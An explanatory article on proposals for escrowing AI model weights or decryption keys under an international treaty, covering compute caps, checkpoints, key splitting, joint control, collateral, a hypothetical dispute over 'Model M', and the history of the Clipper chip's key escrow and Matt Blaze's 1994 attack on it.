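# Escrow of AI model weights and decryption keys under a treaty

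## What conditional release means

Weight escrow is a proposed way for states to give one another evidence about their AI models without handing the models over. A state deposits a sealed copy of a model, or the key to an encrypted copy, with a third party, which opens the seal only if an event on an agreed list occurs. No treaty of this kind exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on highly advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither step includes a means of enforcement or verification. Escrow would belong to a more demanding agreement, under which states accept limits on the models they build and want to check that the others comply.

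*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that such checks let countries pursue shared safety commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them. But the best evidence about a model is the model itself, and anyone who holds a working copy can use it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness a state needs to demonstrate compliance may also make it less secure. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to examine nuclear weapons may also learn the base's weak points. The base's commander can at least cover whatever the inspectors don't need to see. A model can't be shielded so easily, because the file that inspectors need to examine is also the one that must be kept secret.

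### Weights, compute and checkpoints

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Engineers also call them "parameters", though that term strictly includes a few other numbers. The weights start out random. A training program runs text or other data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights and the comparatively short code that runs them make up the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives the number of weights in current systems as hundreds of billions to trillions. At two bytes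 per weight, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Treaty drafters use it because they can count it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft instead prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations and about two years for 10^24. At the same rate per chip, 16,000 H100s would need a little over ten weeks for 10^26. Developers continue to adjust a model with further training after the first version is finished, and a treaty has to settle whether those operations count toward the same total. The draft sets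 a separate cap of 10^23 for them, meant mainly for models that predate the agreement.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. Developers save checkpoints routinely, so that a hardware failure loses them hours of work rather than weeks, and a long run can leave a whole series. The final weights don't show how many operations the training used, since a model's file is the same size whether its developer used half the permitted compute or double. Intermediate checkpoints matter to a treaty because they preserve some evidence of how training proceeded. Under the draft of Scher and colleagues, a state that conducts a training run above 10^22 operations would provide checkpoints, including the final model, to the treaty's technical body on request. Under escrow, the body would get access only once a specified condition was met.

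The condition matters because disclosure cannot be undone. Copying a file leaves the original untouched. Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit connection moves them in under half an hour. The recipient then needs only enough hardware to run the model, not the thousands of chips and weeks it took to train. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold the weights, and a few more would run them. An order to delete the copy does not help much because, according to Harack and colleagues, it is extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

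*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, notes that nobody can recall them after release, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a modest amount of further training) or jailbreaking (crafting inputs to defeat them). Even Scher and colleagues, whose draft would ban a great deal, consider it infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public.

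### The parts of an escrow

Escrow has long been used to handle a milder form of the problem. In a house sale, the buyer does not want to pay before getting the house, and the seller does not want to sign it over before getting paid. So the buyer gives the money to an escrow agent, who releases it to the seller once the signed deed and other papers are in order, or returns it if the sale falls through. The arrangement has four parts, each with a counterpart in a treaty.

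| Part | In a house sale | Under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The buyer's money | Sealed weights, code, training records or keys |
| Custodian | The escrow agent | The person or body that holds the deposit or a share of its key |
| Trigger | The completed paperwork | An event or finding, defined in the treaty, that permits or requires opening |
| Opening | The agent pays the seller | Decryption of all or part of the deposit, for examination under agreed rules |

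Comparing treaty escrow to a house sale makes it look more secure than it is. If an escrow agent steals the buyer's money, the loss shows up in the account and a court can order repayment. A custodian can copy a model without anything going missing, and no court order can take back the knowledge. The buyer and seller of a house also both want the trigger to occur, whereas the state that deposits a model (the depositing party) hopes it never will. An escrow that deters cheating perfectly might never release anything.

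### Encryption, commitments and divided keys

Encryption uses a key, which is a number, to turn a readable file into a scrambled one. In symmetric encryption, the same key turns it back. In asymmetric encryption, anyone can scramble data with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can recover it. Symmetric encryption is much faster, so it suits a huge file of weights, while asymmetric encryption is useful for sending the short symmetric key safely to a custodian. A thief who copies the scrambled file without the key cannot, in practice, recover the weights.

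A commitment is a short string that a state publishes now to fix the content of a file it may show later. The state produces the string by running the file through a hash function, a public procedure that reduces a file of any size to perhaps 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same string. When the state shows the file, an inspector repeats the procedure and compares the results. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash functions in parallel where the stakes are very high. They also describe committing to many pieces of data at once and letting the other side choose a small fraction to see, which fixes the content of all the records while revealing only a few. A commitment proves that the file hasn't changed since the string was published,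 but not that the file was genuine to begin with.

A custodian who holds the whole key can open the deposit alone, even if the treaty forbids it, so the parties split the key into shares and give them to different holders. Unlike half of a password, a properly made share gives its holder no information about the key. The parties also choose a threshold, the number of shares needed for decryption. Under "3 of 5", any three of the five holders can open the deposit together, but fewer cannot. Harack and colleagues describe a related arrangement for data centers, in which two rival states each add a layer of encryption with their own keys, so neither can read the data alone. A variant gives further keys to neutral parties. Requiring every key, however, gives each holder a veto and means that one lost key seals the file permanently, which is a reason to set the threshold below the full number.

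### A key in place of a file

A symmetric key is commonly 256 bits, or 32 bytes, long. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 60 billion times as much space, yet the key controls access to them. There are about 10^77 possible keys of that length, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^50 years to try half.

The depositing party can encrypt the weights, leave encrypted copies in several places (even on its rival's territory) and put only the key into escrow. The parties then have to guard only the key, which is 64 characters long when written out and fits on a card in a safe, rather than 2 terabytes of weights.

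This substitution works only under three conditions. Someone other than the depositing party must keep a copy of the encrypted file, or that party could destroy it and leave the custodians with a useless key. There must be a published commitment to the encrypted file, so that nobody can swap the file unnoticed. Someone must also confirm, before sealing, that the key opens this file and that the file contains the right model, because encrypted weights can't be told apart from encrypted junk of the same size.

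Distributing encrypted copies is convenient, but it also makes a security failure harder to fix. If thieves threaten a vault that holds the only deposited copy of the weights, the custodian can move it. Once many parties hold encrypted copies, a leaked key opens all of them, and re-encrypting the official copy does not protect the others. The encryption must also stay secure for as long as the weights are worth keeping secret. Harack and colleagues expect the cryptographic methods they rely on to remain workable in a world with quantum computers, although individual algorithms will probably need replacing. A copy that a rival took home years earlier would still be encrypted with the old algorithm.

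### The case of Model M

In a hypothetical case, State A and State B belong to a treaty that caps the training compute of any model at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A developer in State A trains Model M, which has 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. M is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process each piece of text. Many large models use only a fraction of theirs at a time, which makes the link between size and compute less direct. State A declares that the training took 5 x 10^25 operations, half the cap, and deposits M under seal. A year later, State B accuses State A of breaking the cap, and State A denies it.

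State B is right about M only if the training used more than twice the declared compute. At the chip speed given earlier, State A's declaration corresponds to 16,000 H100s running for about five weeks. A violation would require more than ten weeks on the same chips, or more than twice as many chips for five weeks.

State B's demand resembles a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that one treaty party requests because it suspects another. Scher and colleagues include such inspections in their draft, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. State B wants access to a file rather than a building, as an ordinary inspector would. Harack and colleagues caution that states can abuse the procedure by requesting access for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The temptation is probably stronger when the sealed file is a rival's best model.

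State B may also suspect that State A trained another large model and never declared it. Opening M would do little to settle that suspicion. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show that it has something far more easily than it can show that it does not, so verification tends to start from declared objects and to look for omissions by other means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method in which data centers keep a register of what their chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. An escrow of M would have to be used alongside a method like this and could not replace it.

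Whether the deposit helps even in a dispute about M depends on choices that the two states made long before the challenge. Early choices also narrow the later ones. If State A deposited M only to show that the model lacked some dangerous ability, for example, the sealed material may not include the checkpoints and records that a quarrel over compute calls for. The parties have to decide, roughly in this order:

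1. What the deposit should be evidence of, whether a limit on compute, the absence of an ability, or simply the fact that M has not changed.
2. What State A must put in (the final weights alone, or also code, checkpoints and training records) and how State B can satisfy itself that the sealed model is the real M.
3. How many shares of the key to make, who receives them, and how many it takes to decrypt.
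4. Who acts as custodian, which country serves as the host state, and what prevents that country from seizing the deposit.
5. Which events count as triggers, what State B has to show, who rules on its request, and whether State A can block the ruling.
6. How the examiners work once the deposit is open. Scher and Thiergart name the main difficulties of testing another country's model: making sure that it is the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and finding tests that are effective.
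7. What finding would establish that M took more than 10^26 operations, and what happens if the examination is inconclusive.
8. How to protect the deposit for as long as M remains valuable or dangerous, and who keeps it if State A leaves the treaty.

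## Deciding what the escrow is for

A deposit can serve as evidence, as a means of joint control or as collateral. If it is evidence, parties who suspect the depositor of breaking the agreement can open it to check. Under joint control, a model runs only while several parties consent, because each holds something the model needs. Collateral is something valuable that a state loses if it breaks the agreement. Proposals tend to mix these purposes, although each calls for a different deposit and gives the parties different reasons to want it opened.

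| Purpose | What the state must deposit | Who gains from opening | What opening costs the depositing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A complete copy of the model, plus any records that bear on the suspicion | The challenging party, and the depositing party if the result clears it | Exposure of the model's abilities and methods, even if there was no violation |
| Joint control | A key, or a piece of the model, without which the model can't run | The depositing party, which wants to use the model | Little, but a refusal to open takes the model out of use |
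| Collateral | Something valuable that the state can't copy or easily replace | Whoever receives the forfeited asset, or nobody if the custodian destroys it | The value of the asset |

The purpose of the escrow matters when the custodians can't agree on what to do. If the escrow is meant to preserve evidence, a deadlock keeps that evidence sealed, which benefits a depositing party with something to hide. Under an escrow meant for joint control, the model can't run until the custodians agree, so a deadlock hurts the depositing party even if it has done nothing wrong.

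One purpose can also defeat another. A custodian holding a deposit as collateral may have to destroy it quickly, before a cheating state can take it back. If the same deposit is also evidence, the custodian would be destroying proof of the violation it was punishing.

No published proposal appears to use the term escrow for holding model weights or their decryption keys under a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes escrow between states by name, but the deposits would be money, other assets or computing power. Two other proposals contain parts of the idea without the name: a draft treaty that lets an international agency demand checkpoints, and a chip design that makes a model's weights unreadable without an outside body's key. A negotiator would therefore have to assemble weight escrow from these parts.

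### Evidence: checkpoints on demand

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closest to a deposit for evidence. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries a version that sets out the rule in detail. Runs below 10^22 operations need no approval, and the treaty's executive council can grant exceptions to the 10^24 limit by a two-thirds vote. For a run between the two, the procedure is as follows:

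1. Before training starts, the state sends the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total number of operations. It also gives the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data, with a log of access and safeguards against copying.
2. The agency may refuse the run if it gets too little access to the data. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend the deadline repeatedly and the state can appeal against excessive delays.
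3. During training, the agency may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. If it finds worrying abilities or behavior, it can order a pause.
4. The agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it determines that a run violated the treaty. It then gives every party enough information to judge whether a violation occurred.

This procedure has no seal, so the agency receives working models. The fourth step has something like a trigger, but it controls only what the agency passes to other states. Under escrow, the developer would instead hand over encrypted checkpoints, which neither the agency nor a thief inside it could read before a trigger. But the agency would lose its early warning, because it can't notice worrying abilities in a checkpoint it can't read.

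How much the seal matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit on training compute. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two recent models that anyone can download, took about 4 x 10^24 and 5 x 10^24 operations to train. The draft's limit is lower, so the agency would collect checkpoints of models trained with less compute than these, and a leak would probably reveal little at first. That could change, because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make future models at the same scale more capable, potentially much more.

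Model M would be a far more sensitive deposit. Its declared 5 x 10^25 operations are fifty times the draft's limit and ten times the figure for gpt-oss-120B. If the treaty between State A and State B kept the draft's proportions, it would monitor runs from 10^24 operations up to its own cap of 10^26. The agency could then demand working copies of the most advanced models that either state is allowed to build, which would give State A much more reason to insist on a seal.

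Opening the deposit exposes an innocent state's secrets as much as a guilty one's. State B learns whether State A cheated and, unless the rules of examination prevent it, a good deal about how M works. If State A complied, this clears its name, which may matter a lot if State B is threatening to retaliate, but State A can't regain any secrecy it lost.

### Joint control: a model that needs permission to run

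*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a mechanism called model locking. A secure processor controls what enters and leaves an AI chip and encrypts any part of the weights that leaves. Researchers can train and test a model on these chips, but the weights are unusable outside the authorized environment. To release or transfer the model, the developer needs a decryption key from an oversight body, which could be a national regulator, a treaty organization or a consortium of safety evaluators. The paper adds that several parties might have to authorize a release jointly, and this is the version that would matter to rival states.

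The oversight body holds a veto over deployment and never has to look inside the model. The parties would learn of a violation when a locked model turned up without authorization. Inspectors would also have to audit training sites to confirm that high-risk projects were using the locking chips, since a developer could otherwise train on ordinary ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that locking limits theft and premature release but doesn't stop the lab that trained the model from running it internally for harmful purposes. In a dispute between states, this is the main worry, because State B fears what State A will do with M, and locking doesn't restrain State A's own developer. To close the gap, the chips would have to block the model from running, even for its developer, unless both states had given current permission. The hardware for ordinary locking isn't ready either. Al Ramiah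 and colleagues class it as difficult to implement and cite an estimate of one to five years of further research.

Scher and Thiergart describe a related method that ties a model to particular chips. Each chip has its own private key, and the developer encrypts the weights so that only those chips can decrypt and run them. Anyone who knows where the chips are therefore knows where all use of the model takes place. However, without substantial hardening, someone with physical access to a chip could extract its private key.

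They also consider dividing the model instead of the key. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, so one party or data center could hold some layers and another the rest. In one arrangement, a single internationally monitored data center performs a small but crucial part of the computation, such as one layer, and unmonitored machines do the rest. Closing that center would stop the model everywhere. However, a party with all the other layers could try to train a replacement for the missing one, which would probably take far less computation than retraining the whole model.

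Joint control of a model has to start before its training. State A's developer has already trained M, and State A can run it. If State A now encrypted a copy and gave State B half of the key, State A could keep using the original, and State B couldn't rule out further copies. The two states could jointly control M's successor if they agreed in advance to train it only on locked chips.

Even with perfect hardware, State A would depend on its rival, State B, for consent to use the model it had deposited. State B could withhold that consent during a trade dispute or at the start of a war, even if State A had kept to the treaty. The more State A's hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on the model, the more leverage State B would have. States might accept this for a model they both consider too dangerous to use alone, but they seem to have little reason to accept it for one they use every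 day.

### Collateral: something to lose

Patell and Guest consider a future in which the United States acquires much more powerful AI than its rivals. The rivals might fear for their survival and attack before the United States could exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would leave them alone, a strategy they call restraint. One of their more speculative answers is escrow, in which the United States would transfer resources to an independent third party and get them back only if it kept its commitments. Their version concerns how a state uses powerful AI, but states could back a compute cap in the same way.

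Collateral deters a violation when the expected loss exceeds the gain. If V is the value of the deposit, p is the probability that the state really loses it after a violation, and G is what the violation is worth to that state, then the condition is:

p x V > G

The three difficulties that Patell and Guest identify each make this condition harder to meet.

**When to return the assets.** If the third party repays on fixed dates, or when AI reaches an agreed level, the United States could wait for the last payment, when V falls to zero, and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest delaying repayment until long after the country reaches a given level of AI, which would give its rivals time to negotiate or catch up. They also suggest depositing something that can stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner keeps using it, and consider AI chips promising for this. The United States could house many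 chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its commitments, the host might be able to seize or destroy the chips. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar idea as a means of verification.

**How much to deposit.** A very large deposit is politically difficult, while a small one won't deter an aggressive government. Powerful AI makes the right amount harder to find, because it could create enough wealth to make a sum that seems enormous today trivial. In the formula, G grows while V stays the same. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.

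A depositor state with powerful AI might take its collateral back by force, using the same military capabilities it was using against its victim. This lowers p. The custodian could reduce the danger by destroying the collateral as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the aggressor would have to strike the victim and the escrow at the same time.

The more State A values a violation, the larger the deposit needed to deter it. At 2025 prices, the 16,000 H100s that could have trained M cost roughly $500 million. Suppose State A houses that many in a third country and thinks it has an even chance of losing them if it breaks the cap. Its expected loss is $250 million, which would not deter a violation it valued at $10 billion. To deter that violation, the deposit would have to be worth more than $20 billion, or about 640,000 H100s at the same price. The chips would also lose value as newer ones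 came out, so State A would have to keep adding more.

One advantage of collateral over a public promise is that a deposit already in a foreign country would still be at stake under the next government. Patell and Guest point out that a government's intentions can change because new people take office or because the same people change their minds as they become more powerful.

Weights make poor collateral. Since State A keeps its own copy of M, it loses nothing if the custodian destroys the deposit. The custodian could penalize State A only by releasing M to State B or to the public. Releasing M to State B would reward State B for making an accusation, and a public release might spread a model that both states considered dangerous.

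Patell and Guest think it very unlikely at present that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty, and they say it is far from obvious that it should. Recent American policy is also hostile to keeping chips abroad. Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* reports that on November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. His stated reason was that China would take them. According to India TV's *'China will take all of them'*, he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials about the plan, so it may come to nothing. Still, a president who objects to chips abroad because a rival might seize them is unlikely to agree to a plan that places them abroad to make seizure possible.

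### What governments have agreed to

No government appears to have proposed any of these arrangements. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the two presidents met later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place.

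The planned agenda is modest. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Each country could do that by describing its own methods, without letting the other test its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials haven't said publicly who would staff the planned channel for reporting incidents or what would happen after an alert.

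Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the talks' written statements. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the visit, but he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

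Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can accommodate. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Escrow would require much more of them, since each would have to trust a custodian with a model it regards as a strategic asset.

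In a paper the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, Shih and colleagues look at how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that somebody can check. A compute cap is easy to state as such a claim, for example "the training of Model M used no more than 10^26 operations", but a promise of restraint is much harder to put in that form before someone breaks it.

Shih and colleagues divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and regard the three as complementary. Escrow would probably need something from each: an institution to supervise the deposit, cryptographic proof that nobody has altered it, and perhaps chips that enforce a lock. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Finding arrangements that both countries can accept will take further research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

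### Whether simpler checks would do

The best argument for escrow is that it preserves evidence before anyone has a reason to destroy it. If State A kept M at home under a published commitment, State B could detect a later change to the file but couldn't force State A to produce it. A custodian's copy would survive a change of government, the developer's bankruptcy or the deliberate destruction of State A's copy. Examiners could also test the original M with methods invented years after its training, whereas inspectors can't go back and watch the training again.

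Escrow may also be easier for states to accept than inspection on demand. Scher and colleagues list leakage of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own proposal. With a sealed deposit, a state that complies can hope never to reveal anything. It still risks false accusations and theft, but it doesn't routinely have to show its best model to foreign officials.

The case for doing without escrow starts from the fact that violations of a compute cap happen in data centers. A run large enough to break the cap leaves traces in power consumption and computer logs, and many employees would know about it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could work on site alongside the staff of labs and data centers, question them about their work and physically examine the equipment. Together with digital records,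 these simple techniques would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run.

Some of the groundwork exists in both countries. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, as The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI labs, with the same access as employees while a model is in training. But both approaches are domestic, and State B would have little reason to believe State A's inspectors unless the treaty let State B's own people, or neutral ones, join them.

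Inspectors may also be able to check a computation without taking custody of the model. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a system with two computers, the Hasher and the Auditor. The Hasher calculates hashes of all the output files and can do nothing else with them. The Auditor selects a small fraction of the traffic, repeats the calculation inside a secure environment, and checks that the hash matches. If the exchange complied with the treaty and the inputs reproduced the recorded output, the Auditor releases only a signed message confirming this. This procedure checks how someone uses a model, so verifying a compute cap would require a version designed for training. But inspectors would get an answer without storing a rival's weights for years.

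Escrow can also create the danger it is meant to control. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for a different kind of escrow, in which the Chinese state would hold the identities of the people behind AI agents and release them only through due process. It proposes choosing the design that achieves a legitimate aim with the least intrusion on the party at risk. If that party mainly fears the state, escrow to the state concentrates the capability it fears. The paper recommends against using escrow at all where judicial oversight can't restrain the escrow authority. A treaty would find that condition hard to meet, because no court could reliably restrain a great power that decided to seize a rival's model.

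On balance, reporting and inspection should come first, since escrow can't reveal a model that a state hides. Once they are in place, a sealed deposit is most useful when the cap is high enough for the models to be valuable secrets, and when an accusation may come long after training ends. Under a cap as low as the one in MIRI's draft, direct access to checkpoints may be enough.

Model M meets both conditions for escrow, so evidence is the sensible purpose for its deposit. It is too late for joint control, and chips would be better collateral than a file that State A can copy. The two states therefore agree to use the deposit to help answer one question: whether M's training exceeded 10^26 operations. This commits State A to sealing the code, checkpoints and training records along with the final weights. State B agrees to rely first on reports and inspections, and to ask for the deposit only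 if they don't settle the question.

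## What the Clipper chip showed about key escrow

The best-known attempt at key escrow is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in April 1993 and that was defunct by 1996. The government would keep each chip's key in two halves and combine them only for a lawful wiretap. Like State A and State B, it had to decide who would hold the halves, who could ask for them and how to stop users from cheating.

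The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, traces the plan to a device that AT&T, then his employer, announced in 1992, which plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, hurriedly designed an alternative whose calls the government could decrypt. AT&T agreed to adopt the NSA's design and recalled the original model. In return, the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

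### From the factory to the wiretap

The chip encrypted speech with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the existing public standard, so an attacker trying every key would have about 17 million times as many to try. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed Skipjack at the government's invitation, and Miles Smid managed the escrow program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their paper *Key Escrowing Today* explains that the secrecy protected the escrow, because if the design were public, a programmer could write software that used the strong cipher without depositing a key.

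For each call, the two telephones established a separate session key and used it to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also had a permanent, unique device key and a family key shared by all the chips. The device key served only to let the government recover session keys.

Technicians created the device keys in a high-security facility, with officers present from the two custodians, NIST (part of the Commerce Department) and a division of the Treasury. For each device key, a computer generated a random number of the same length and compared the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. One custodian got the random number and the other got the result. With 4 bits instead of 80, a key of 1011 and a random number of 0110 give 1101. Comparing 0110 with 1101 the same way gives back 1011, but either number alone leaves all 16 possible keys equally likely. The officers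 carried the numbers away on floppy disks, under a further layer of encryption, and each custodian kept four copies in double-locked safes.

At the start of a call, each chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained:

- the session key, encrypted with the device key (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the other data to reveal tampering (16 bits)

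The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key before sending it. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call until it received an access field with a valid checksum. To listen in, investigators would go through the following steps:

1. They obtain a court order and take it to the telephone company, which relays the calls to a government monitoring site.
2. A special computer at the site opens the access field with the family key and displays the chip's serial number.
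3. The investigators send both custodians the serial number and a certificate stating the legal basis for the wiretap, its duration and which special computer they will use. A government attorney confirms that the wiretap is lawful.
4. Two officers from each custodian bring their half of the device key to the site, check that the computer is the one on the certificate, and load the disks. The computer combines the halves.
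5. The device key reveals the session key, which decrypts both sides of the conversation.
6. When the court order expires, the investigators erase the device key and the custodians receive confirmation. If it doesn't arrive, the custodians alert the Justice Department.

The custodians relied on the certificate when they released their halves of the device key, and did not judge the case for the wiretap themselves. The complete key could decrypt any recorded call made with that chip, including calls from before or after the period of the court order, and only the duty to erase the key limited its use.

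### Blaze's attack

The NSA gave Blaze several prototype cards that used the same escrow system to encrypt email and computer files, and agreed that he could publish what he found. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze 1994) examined how the chips forced users to send a valid access field. Blaze found that the receiving chip could not tell whether the first 80 bits of the field contained the session key, because it did not have the sender's device key. It could only test the 16-bit checksum.

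A 16-bit number has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. If a user fed the chip a random 128-bit string as the access field, the checksum would therefore be right about once in 65,536 attempts. The user's own card would test any string and report whether it was valid. Each test took 38 milliseconds, so the average search took:

65,536 x 0.038 seconds = 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

Half of all searches would finish within 29 minutes, although about one in seven would take more than 83. Sixty cards working together would cut the average to under 45 seconds. The user could then send the fake field with a message, and an ordinary chip at the other end would accept it. Investigators who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. Blaze built a file storage program that worked this way, and apart from the delay, it behaved exactly like a version that obeyed the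 rules.

Two users who cooperated didn't need to search. The receiver's chip could generate and load its own access field, while the sender transmitted none. *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, by Frankel and Yung, later reported further attacks on Clipper and other escrow designs. In one of them, a user defeated the escrow without the long search by attaching the access field from one device to messages from another.

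Blaze's methods let users keep the government's strong encryption while blocking the government's access to their messages, which was the outcome the scheme was meant to prevent. None of the methods exposed anyone's messages.

Denning and Smid, who defended the scheme, wrote that the attack wasn't practical for live telephone calls and that AT&T's telephone device gave users no way to test access fields. The production cards would also count invalid fields and could pause or lock after too many. Blaze agreed about telephone calls but warned that a lockout would let a saboteur disable someone's card by sending it noise. He thought a longer checksum would be more robust. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search on one card would take about five years on average, but making room for the extra bits could mean redesigning much of the system. NIST (1994) replied to Blaze's draft that the technology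 had met its basic design objective of providing secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps.

### Why Clipper failed

Blaze's paper made the front page of the New York Times, but he thinks escrow would probably have failed without it, only more slowly. Before he found the flaw, nearly everyone who commented on the plan had opposed it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records comments from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. The count overstates how many people had formed their own view, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments. But the objections covered most of the reasons the chip later failed.

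Fifteen of the industry organizations and 193 individuals objected to the cipher's secrecy, which kept outsiders from evaluating it. The government had invited a small group of independent cryptographers to review the cipher, Skipjack, and they found no significant risk that it had a backdoor or could be broken by known methods. Their finding didn't cover weaknesses elsewhere in the system, such as the short checksum. NIST replied to the critics that publishing the cipher would let manufacturers build devices without escrow.

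Some critics argued that the government could not act as an independent custodian. The two agencies that would hold the keys answered to the same president as the Justice Department, which wrote the release procedures, and the FBI, which would be the first to use the keys. The government had not named the custodians when it asked for comments. NIST replied that their identity was a policy matter, separate from the technical standard, but it was one of the most important facts for people deciding whether to trust the system.

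Foreign buyers had even less reason to accept the arrangement, because it would give the United States a way to listen to their calls. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a license to export it. The government offered to approve escrowed products more readily, but foreign customers could buy unescrowed encryption from manufacturers outside the United States. Eight industry organizations warned that the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad.

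Clipper also made encryption more expensive just as it was becoming almost free. Blaze points out that Clipper required a special chip when ordinary software could increasingly do the job. Only AT&T ever released a full product based on the system, and the Justice Department was the only significant buyer. The government kept promoting escrow as "key recovery", then relaxed the export rules at the end of the 1990s and gave up. A British proposal from the same period had similar flaws, according to *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems*. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) was formally withdrawn on October 19, 2015, according to its catalog entry.

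### The general case against escrow

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, published a broader critique in 1997 and updated it in 1998. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1998) examined what would follow from the government's requirements, regardless of the details of particular systems. Officials wanted access to all encrypted data within about two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge.

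Each requirement removes a safeguard. Users can't object to a mistaken or fraudulent key release they don't know about. Custodians with a two-hour deadline may not have time to check a doubtful request. In a system that covers everyone, a huge number of people may ask for keys, and the United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies.

Abelson and colleagues also argue that escrow creates its own dangers. Staff can abuse their access out of greed or ideology, or under blackmail. A store of keys attracts attackers who would never bother with a single user. Escrow also keeps a recorded call readable for as long as the key exists, whereas without it the two callers can destroy the key when they hang up, so that nobody can decrypt the recording later. Splitting the keys reduces some of these risks, but it at least doubles the cost of the custodians, and someone still has to assemble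 the whole key at the end.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" considers it fairly easy to make sure that authorized people can recover a key, and far harder to make sure that nobody else can. It doesn't try to weigh the risks against the benefits to law enforcement, and says that the advocates of escrow should make that case.

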